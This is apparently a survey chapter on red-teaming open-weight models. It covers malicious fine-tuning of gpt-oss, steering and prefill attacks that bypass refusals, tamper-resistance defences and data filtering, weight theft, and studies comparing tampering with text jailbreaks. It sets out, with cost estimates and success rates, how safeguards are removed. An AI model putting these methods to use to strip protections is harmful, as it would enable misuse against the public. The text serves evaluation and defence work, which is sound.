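Someone who has the weights can also run the model without the provider's protections. Input filters and output classifiers are separate programs, so whoever runs the model can leave them out, even if the developer published them alongside the weights. There is also no account to ban. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

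Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, anyone else can download it. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

### Measuring the cost of an attack

An attacker who has the weights can produce any state in the model's activation space, as can anyone who can overwrite activations freely. The set of reachable states is therefore the same for two models of equal width, even if one knows a great deal about dangerous viruses and the other knows nothing about them.

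Writing activations doesn't give the attacker new knowledge, because they would already have to know a dangerous laboratory protocol to choose the vectors that make the model print it. The important questions are whether the model can supply something the attacker lacks and how much effort it takes to extract it.

Let $a$ be anything that a weight holder might do to a model with weights $\theta$, such as steering it, fine-tuning it or connecting it to a search engine. If $Q(\theta_a)$ is the resulting system's score on some harmful task, the cheapest way to reach a score of $q$ costs

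$$C_\theta(q) = \min\{\,\mathrm{cost}(a) : Q(\theta_a) \ge q\,\}$$

The cost includes computing, data and expertise. A tester who finds a procedure that works has an upper limit on $C_\theta(q)$, since a cheaper one may exist. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, it also matters what attackers could do anyway with the set $\mathcal{O}$ of models that are already available:

$$\Delta(q) = \min_{\theta' \in \mathcal{O}} C_{\theta'}(q) - C_\theta(q)$$

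If $\Delta(q)$ is zero or negative, the new model doesn't make that task any cheaper. Developers call this comparison marginal risk.

In the running case, the tester has shown that someone who holds the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model can get past its refusals with almost no effort. This is worth knowing, but it is true of most open models, and it doesn't show whether the answers the model would otherwise withhold are useful.

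Running a large model can cost more than removing its refusals. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory at 16 bits per weight, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, which still takes four of Nvidia's B300 chips. A home computer has far less memory than that, but an attacker can rent the hardware.

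### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a determined attacker will modify an open model before using it. They therefore object to assessing its risks by how often the released version refuses harmful requests, as developers used to do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

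The study's imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The attacker also has OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored replies.

They first trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with slight tuning of the settings it kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. Some of these collections contained laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with access to a terminal and a browser.

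The researchers compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
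| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both at 0% | Not compared |

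Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. After training, it did better on them than the human experts, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

Training hardly improved the model's hacking. It had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. It would solve an estimated 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public source code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

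OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add little to the risk from existing open models, and OpenAI released it.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers didn't apply malicious fine-tuning to the others, so those models were easier to misuse than they appeared. The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain, because it depends on OpenAI having found roughly the best attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't try giving the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from its training data. On the four outside tests,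 which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the fine-tuned model matched o3, so its margin below High wasn't large.

### Later tests of the same kind

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a similar fine-tuning study before it released Inkling in July 2026. It combined that study with its own safety tests and tests by four outside organisations (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026). It also examined versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. After considering both whether Inkling was more capable than other open models and whether it would make harmful abilities easier to use, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

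In December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy for testing every model it plans to release openly. It runs the tests without the guardrails of its online service, and they cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes three levels. At the lowest level, DeepSeek can release a model after routine checks because it is weaker than the best open model in the field concerned. A model that matches or beats the best open model needs a further analysis against fixed red lines. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only when that analysis shows an ample safety margin.

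The site noticed a day later that DeepSeek had taken the document down, so it's unclear whether the policy still applies. If the tests the document describes only remove the service's guardrails, they are also weaker than malicious fine-tuning, because the model's own refusals are still in place.

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek all compare a new model with existing open models. This makes sense for a single release but can go wrong over a series. If five developers each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a dangerous task, each can say it added little, yet attackers end up with a model that is 15 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. DeepSeek's red lines would help, provided they don't move when other companies release stronger models.

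*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Under the framework, developers should consider the whole range of altered models that others might make from theirs, and test safeguards against steering, compression, merging with other models and several other kinds of modification. The paper reports that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range.

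### Training a model to resist modification

Some researchers try to raise $C_\theta(q)$ by training a model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a dangerous ability. One approach simulates the attack during training. Let $A_K(\theta)$ be the weights that an attacker would have after $K$ steps of harmful fine-tuning from $\theta$. The developer then minimises something like

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big(A_K(\theta)\big)$$

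The first term keeps the published model useful, the second makes it behave safely even after the simulated attack, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. TAR, a well-known method of this type, takes a lot of compute because every training step includes a small attack. Like latent adversarial training, it prepares a model only for attacks up to a chosen size. A real attacker can take more than $K$ steps, or use different data or a different learning rate.

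Another method, circuit breaking, works directly on the activations. With $b$ for a harmless text, $h$ for a harmful one and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, its objective is roughly

$$\lVert x(b;\theta) - x(b;\theta_0)\rVert + \mu\,\max\{0,\ \cos\big(x(h;\theta),\,x(h;\theta_0)\big)\}$$

Training leaves the activations for harmless texts unchanged. It rotates those for harmful texts until they are perpendicular to their original directions, so the later layers can't use them.

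These methods have a poor record against people who hold the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests in which fine-tuning consistently undid them within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Latent adversarial training had milder side effects in the Llama-3 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues.

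A likely reason for these failures is that the training hides knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which a little more training can remove. Circuit breaking fits this description well because it usually trains a low-rank correction and leaves the original weights in place.

Research published in 2026 still finds weaknesses in defences against malicious fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks work against them, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why they erode when the attacker keeps training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes using stronger simulated attacks, but a real attacker can still go beyond them.

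Success claims in this field are also hard to compare because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. The paper offers a common set of tests and tries many training settings for each attack and model. This matters because a defence may hold at one learning rate and fail at another, and an attacker with the weights can try any of them.

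### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, removing documents related to biological threats from the data for only some of the models.

The filter first looks for documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version discards all of these, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The milder version, used for the last 50 billion tokens, discards only those that a small language model trained on labelled examples classifies as dangerous. This removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

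The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on texts about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking or similar methods.

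This is a much better result than those of the methods above, but 10,000 steps is less work than it sounds. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the attack needs

$$6 \times (6.9\times 10^{9}) \times (3\times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2\times 10^{19}$$

operations. One Nvidia H100, running at 40% of its top speed, would finish in about nine hours. At $3 an hour, that costs less than $30. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues assume could continue for far longer than anyone has tested. They could even train the whole model again on unfiltered data, which by the same calculation costs about $48,000.

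The filter can't raise $C_\theta(q)$ very far for a model this small, because the attacker can always start over. It could protect a large model much more, since starting over might cost many millions. The attacker's main difficulty would then be finding enough good text on the subject, which no amount of computing can solve. It is not yet known whether the resistance seen at 6.9 billion parameters carries over to larger models.

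Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put relevant material in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two defences work better together. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to consult.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the biology text in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction and was about as good at general tasks. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. A model can evidently learn a subject from half the usual number of documents, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to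 removing too little.

Evidence from biological models is less encouraging. These models learn from genetic sequences instead of text, and developers have started to leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2, whose training data was filtered in this way. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations in the model's hidden layers, could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained without filtering. An attacker using this method only has to read activations and doesn't need to fine-tune the model. Evo 2 had presumably learned enough from harmless sequences to represent dangerous ones usefully.

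A capable language model might likewise work out some of what the filter removed. Thinking Machines Lab raises this possibility and treats the usefulness of filtering as an open research question. Filtering targets knowledge, so it probably does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge, such as writing threats or propaganda.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a closed model's weights can give an attacker the same access as an open model would. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer's security to steal weights. It also defines five levels of protection, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states.

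In October 2026, attackers obtained some weights from Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the company first noticed on October 6 that someone was misusing internal credentials, and said it had found no sign of access to customers' models or data. On October 24, attackers got into one of its development machines by exploiting a security incident at an outside cloud provider. In November, the company confirmed that the attackers had reached some customers' secrets, training datasets and incomplete model weights.

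An incomplete copy may be useless, because a transformer doesn't run properly without all of its layers. A partial copy is more serious if a customer's model is a small LoRA correction to a public model, because the correction may take up very little space and the thief can download the rest. The case also shows that a company's weights can be exposed through its suppliers, however well it protects its own machines.

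Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model without the provider's classifiers. Outside testers sometimes get similar access. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided a version of its newest flagship model with no biological safeguards, and others with only some of them switched off. An early version without the outer classifiers rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening, while every version with full protection refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused every request in the test without help from the classifiers.

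The early version would have given a thief this help immediately. With the updated version, the thief would first have had to remove the refusals, which evidence from open models suggests takes few resources. The version without safeguards is therefore a more realistic guide to what a thief could get from the model. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, though not clearly better than its predecessors. A thief could also fine-tune the model further, so even the version without safeguards shows only what they would start with.

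Developers of closed models have recently put more emphasis on this risk. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 1 December 2026 that they would slow down, partly to strengthen the security of their weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody would need to steal weights to misuse them if a freely downloadable model were as good as the best closed one. So the gap in ability between the two is a rough measure of what a thief gains, and of how long a closed model's abilities stay out of reach for everyone else.

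*Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap between open and closed models at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its general capability index, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate predates the closed models released in the autumn, so the gap may have changed.

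The gap appears to be larger in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as a closed model from February on short hacking tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer exercises in simulated networks. That is a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

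Open models have improved a lot since the fine-tuned gpt-oss failed on every simulated network in 2025. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

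## Testing whether failure at one access level predicts failure at another

Steering gets past the model's refusals in the running case, but almost surely no prompt reproduces the steered state. A model that fails under steering or fine-tuning may still be more likely to fail under text attacks. Researchers can test this by attacking many models in both ways and comparing the results.

### Predicting and bounding

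Let $T(m)$ be the success rate of the best text attack that anyone has tried on model $m$, and $U(m)$ the success rate of some tampering attack. The tampering attack predicts the text attacks if a formula such as $T(m) \approx a + b\,U(m)$ has small errors. It bounds them if $U(m) \ge T(m)$ for every model. An attack can do one without the other, as these made-up numbers show:

| Model | Best text attack | Tampering attack X | Tampering attack Y |
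|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 95% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 95% | 30% |

Attack X's result is an upper bound on the text attacks' result for all three models, but it doesn't show which model is weakest. Attack Y's result is always half the text result, so it can be used to predict the text result exactly but is not an upper bound.

Someone who has the weights can also send text, so their best possible attack does at least as well as the best possible prompt. But this guarantee doesn't cover the particular fine-tuning run that a tester tries. $T(m)$ is only a lower limit on what text can do, because a better prompt may exist. A finding that $U(m) \ge T(m)$ therefore applies only to known attacks, and a new text attack could reverse the inequality.

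### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Che and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of text and tampering attacks on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

The measure of knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The more an attack raised the score, the more successful it was. Each attack had to use the same prompt or edit for every question, so that it would draw out knowledge and not just force a particular answer.

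Two of the five text attacks used gradients to search for tokens, one searched for text that looked probable, one had a language model write and improve the prompt, and one used a prompt written by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, two perturbed the embeddings or the activations at layer 5, and one deleted 15% of the weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless Wikipedia text.

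The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best checkpoint from each of five methods. RMU disturbs the activations that dangerous texts produce, and ELM trains the model to answer as if it had never learned the subject. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a general test of written answers.

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
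| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology texts did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then tried their own text attack, which they had kept secret from the other authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

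Fine-tuning therefore has a good record as an upper estimate of what text attacks can do, but the estimate can be very loose. Text attacks raised the circuit-breaking model's score by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. The experiment can't show whether there are much better prompts that nobody found or whether tampering greatly overstates what text can do to this model.

Some of the fine-tuning attacks trained the model on the same kind of dangerous material that the unlearning was meant to remove, so they could have beaten the text attacks partly by teaching it again. But reteaching is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In other runs, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and such a step can hardly teach a model what it needs to answer questions about weapons.

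Che and colleagues say that every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of its unlearning within 16 steps and with at most 128 examples, although their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. TAR resisted most of these attacks but made the model much less fluent.

### Which attacks carry information about text

The fine-tuning attacks that gave the best upper estimate weren't the most reliable predictors. Success under embedding and activation edits, pruning and harmless fine-tuning correlated with success under the five text attacks. Only pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated clearly with success under the secret attack. A plausible reason is that these two don't target the hidden knowledge, so they measure how easily any disturbance brings it back.

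Che and colleagues also analyzed a grid of results for 65 models and 11 attacks. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so three numbers roughly describe a model's resistance to all 11 attacks. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. Part of the result, though, is due to the text attacks being similar to one another. Their success rates had pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations between text and tampering attacks were generally weaker. The first component mainly separates the two attacks that fine-tune the model on biology texts from the other nine.

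A more direct test is whether tampering results help someone who already has text results. The researchers fitted formulas to predict the success of the worst text attack from the success of a few other attacks. They held out all the models of one unlearning method at a time and checked the formulas on those models. With four attacks as inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering.

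This is a modest gain, and some of it may come from the choice of inputs. Each figure is for the best-performing set of four attacks. With one text attack held out, the other five form only 5 such sets, but there are 330 when the six tampering attacks are included. The best of 330 sets would probably beat the best of 5 even if tampering added nothing. On the other hand, the known text attacks are unusually similar to one another, which makes them easier to predict from text results. A new text attack might be less similar, and tampering results might then improve the prediction more.

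Tampering results didn't consistently improve predictions of how well the average text attack would work. Che and colleagues also used tampering results on WMDP-Bio to predict scores on the institute's own biology test, but the correlations were weak except, again, for pruning and harmless fine-tuning.

The 65 models are also not independent samples. All descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and eight checkpoints from one training run differ much less than eight separately trained models would. The 64 successes are therefore closer to eight independent observations than to 64, and Che and colleagues advise against using their p-values as formal tests.

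### Refusals are a harder case

The evidence is thinner for refusals, the running case. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on those eight, but not on the ninth, which was trained to comply with everything. Similarly, text attacks raised the biology score of the original model in the table above more than tampering did. Fine-tuning seems to outperform text attacks mainly when training has suppressed something that an attack can release.

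Across only nine models, the success of tampering showed no clear correlation with the success of the five standard text attacks. It did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering gave an upper estimate for the five standard attacks but not for Cascade, which is stronger, because tampering generally didn't exceed Cascade's success.

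In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) studied a larger and more varied sample of 33 models from several families, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They combined six text attacks into a simulated attacker who tries 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests and succeeds on a request if any prompt works. They then compared how well three tests that need little compute predict that attacker's success. The tests used soft prompts optimised with gradients, a forced opening of the reply, and the harmful request with no attack.

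Plain requests ranked the models best. Across families, their rank correlation with the simulated attacker was 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two methods. They were a poor guide to the attacker's actual success rate, since most models comply with under 5% of plain requests unless they are extremely weak. Soft prompts estimated that rate better and worked better with fewer than 50 requests. The full attack took about 29 minutes of computing per request on an Nvidia H100, compared with five seconds for soft prompts and one second for plain requests.

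Results at one access level can predict results at another quite well, but write access may not be necessary for that. To find out which of two models is safer against text attacks, a tester could start by asking both several hundred harmful questions. The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of models, which ranged from ones that anybody can break to ones with special defences. Ranking similarly well-defended models would be harder. Several of the 33 models were also successive checkpoints of a single model.

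### Steering and a forced opening

Mishra and colleagues approached the question from the other side and looked for a model on which the two kinds of attack come apart. They compared steering with the one-word forced opening on seven models:

| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
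| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

According to the paper, the test used 572 requests. That number fits the first two columns but not the third, which gives the steering results, because no whole number of requests out of 572 rounds to 98.0% or 91.0%. Every steering figure is a whole percentage, so that column probably comes from about 100 requests.

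On most of these models both attacks nearly always work. The last row gives measured results for the running case.

How much should the 91% change a tester's opinion of the model's resistance to text? Let $V$ mean that the model is vulnerable to text attacks and $F$ that it failed under steering. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(\text{not } V \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid V)}{P(F \mid \text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)}$$

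The first factor on the right measures how informative the failure is. If steering works on almost every model, whether or not text attacks do, this factor is close to 1 and the tester should hardly change their mind. In the table, steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on all seven models, including the one where the forced opening never worked. A failure of steering would be far more informative because it is rare.

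The last row shows no successes in 572 attempts, so the true success rate on similar requests is probably below about 0.5%, but only for this opening. The attack also requires prefilling, so someone who can only send a message can't use it, and the comparison doesn't include any attack they could use.

Others have attacked this kind of model with text. Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed the training, report success rates for six attacks on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs:

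| Attack | Original model | With LAT and other safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompts written by another model | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient search) | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus gradient search | 16.5% | 0.0% |

They say that in some cases most of the replies their automatic judge counted as harmful may have been harmless, so the true rates could be even lower. But they wrote prompts by hand that got past the trained model's refusals, so the model is vulnerable to text at least occasionally, even though the forced opening always failed.

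A one-word opening is also a weak form of prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested five versions each of 23 kinds of opening on 179 requests. On average across six large open models, a generic friendly opening worked for 19.6% of requests, one that mentioned the subject for 47.1%, and the best kind for 73.7%. For gpt-oss-120b, the success rate was 25% with the openings in one place and at least 99% with them in another. Stopping after the first failure would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable these models are to prefilling.

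The 91% is best read as the share of requests the steered model no longer refused, because it comes from the same check for stock refusal phrases that was so misleading in Akar's tests. Nobody has measured how many of those answers would help an attacker.

### Evidence from larger models

None of the larger 2026 studies repeats the whole comparison by Che and colleagues, with many text and tampering attacks on the same set of large models, but several cover parts of it.

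*TamperBench* ran nine tampering attacks on 21 models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. It scored answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and accepted only settings that lowered the model's general knowledge score by at most 10%. Without that limit, an attack could look successful even if it had ruined the model. For instance, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when the search maximised harmfulness alone.

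Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning worked just as well on larger models, with scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. TamperBench didn't run text attacks, so its results can't show whether a model's tampering score predicts its text-attack score. Prediction would be difficult because the worst-case scores of ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all lay between 0.86 and 0.90. Like attack X in the made-up example, strong tampering succeeds on every model and leaves almost no differences to predict from.

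Weaker tampering preserves more of the differences between models. With at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 without a defence and 0.07 with Booster, a defence the researchers had tuned against that attack. Under full-strength fine-tuning, every model in the same comparison, defended or not, scored at least 0.82. A mild attack is therefore probably better for comparing models, and a strong one for getting an upper estimate. This fits the results on unlearning, where pruning and harmless fine-tuning were the better predictors.

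Disagreement between measures of harmfulness also makes this hard to test. In TamperBench, changes in the main harmfulness score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes in three other measures of harmful answers. If measures of the same behaviour agree only this well, a weak correlation between the results of text attacks and tampering attacks could come from the scoring as easily as from the attacks.

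The study of prefilling offers a rough comparison on three large models, because it also tested versions whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. The edited versions answered 78.2% of the harmful requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The unedited models reached 75%, nearly 100% and at least 99%, respectively, when the attacker could try every prefilled opening. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant in both cases, as one would expect if failure at one access level predicts failure at another. But three models can't establish a correlation, and the prefilling attacker had 115 attempts at each request, compared with five for the edited models.

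Attacks with similar success rates can differ in what they give the attacker. When another model compared pairs of answers from editing and prefilling, it chose the edited model's answer about nine times out of ten for the Qwen models, but the answer from prefilling in 87% of cases for gpt-oss.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about why the access levels might be linked. The researchers steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits that have no obvious connection with refusing, such as openness or sycophancy, and then tried two simple text attacks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attacks' success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In every model except the smallest, the effect depended strongly on how closely the steering vector aligned with the refusal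 vector, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 for one of the attacks. Removing the part of the steering vector that overlapped with the refusal vector weakened the effect. The three larger Qwen models became more sensitive with size.

This suggests that steering and text attacks partly have to overcome the same mechanism, so a model in which that mechanism is weak would plausibly do badly against both. A provider who steers a closed model for an innocent reason, such as making it friendlier, may also make it easier to attack with text, which is all its customers can send.

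### How far the two papers conflict

Che and colleagues report results about groups of models, while Mishra and colleagues prove theorems about single steered states, so their findings don't contradict each other. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses in a town will burn down without knowing which ones.

The LAT-trained model is compatible with both papers. Its 91% under steering is higher than every text result so far, as an upper estimate should be, and the large gap is just what Mishra and colleagues warn about. If $T$ is the best text result found so far and $T^*$ is what the best possible prompt would achieve, the tester knows that

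$$T \le T^*$$

and has some reason to expect $T^* \le U$. The first inequality is certain for the requests tested. The second rests on experience with other models and attacks, and Cascade shows that it can fail. For this model, $T$ is somewhere around 7% and $U$ around 91%, although the two figures come from different requests and different ways of judging the replies.

Neither paper's conclusions should be applied outside these limits. Mishra and colleagues are right that failure under steering doesn't prove a risk from ordinary users, but it would be too strong to say that it is no evidence of one, because tampering results did carry some information about text attacks on unlearned models. The data from Che and colleagues support using tampering tests as evidence about text attacks for unlearning. For refusals, their data cover nine related models and show no clear correlation between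 tampering results and ordinary text attacks, so a tester who reports 91% as the likely danger from chat users would be going well beyond the evidence.

A better text attack would raise the lower figure of 7%, and a long, varied search that failed to find one would make the upper figure of 91% less plausible. More steering experiments on this model wouldn't narrow the range by much.

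## Choosing the access level that sets the bar

After measuring how often a model fails under text attacks, fine-tuning and steering, a tester still has to decide which failures count against it. The tester can count only failures that attackers can cause in the actual deployment, add a safety margin to that, or assume that attackers will eventually have the weights. A more demanding standard counts bad internal states even if no attacker causes them.

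### Judging by the access attackers have

Mishra and colleagues hold that a failure under steering counts only where attackers can steer the model. They compare steering to a brain implant that moves a person's muscles from outside. Such a movement doesn't show that anybody could talk the person into making it. They want benchmarks to report separately how easily prompts exploit a model and how easily internal edits control it.

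The best argument against combining steering and text attacks in one score is that the score would be hard to act on. Mishra and colleagues used steering to get past the refusals of all seven models they tried, so every one would fail a test that included it, and a developer who made text attacks much harder would see little improvement in the score. They also point out that some prompts may work by a mechanism unrelated to steering, so a model that resisted steering could still be easy to attack with text.

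But attackers' access can change after the test. A provider may add a fine-tuning service, start returning log probabilities, or publish the weights a year later. The standard can account for such changes if testers list foreseeable access as well as present access, and repeat the tests when either changes. These steps still don't help with prompts that nobody has discovered yet.

### Adding a safety margin

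Che and colleagues want testers to put language models under more stress than the models should face in use, as engineers do with structures, because text tests show only the failures that somebody has managed to trigger. Their tampering attacks, which test this safety margin, also needed less computing than the best text attacks.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that auditors who can only send text can't examine a model rigorously. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British security think tank RUSI, summarises their reasons. These auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misjudge why the model responded as it did.

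The main objection to comparing access to a load is that access levels don't lie on a single scale, as loads do. A beam that holds three tonnes will also hold two, and engineers can say how many times the expected load it bears. With unlimited write access, a tester who steers as hard as necessary can make any model fail, just as enough weight will collapse any bridge.

One reply is to limit the edit and measure how much larger it is than anything text has achieved. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{edit}}$ be the length of the shortest edit along a steering direction that makes the model comply, and $\varepsilon_{\text{text}}$ the furthest that any known prompt has moved the activations in that direction. A rough safety factor is then

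$$k = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{edit}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{text}}}$$

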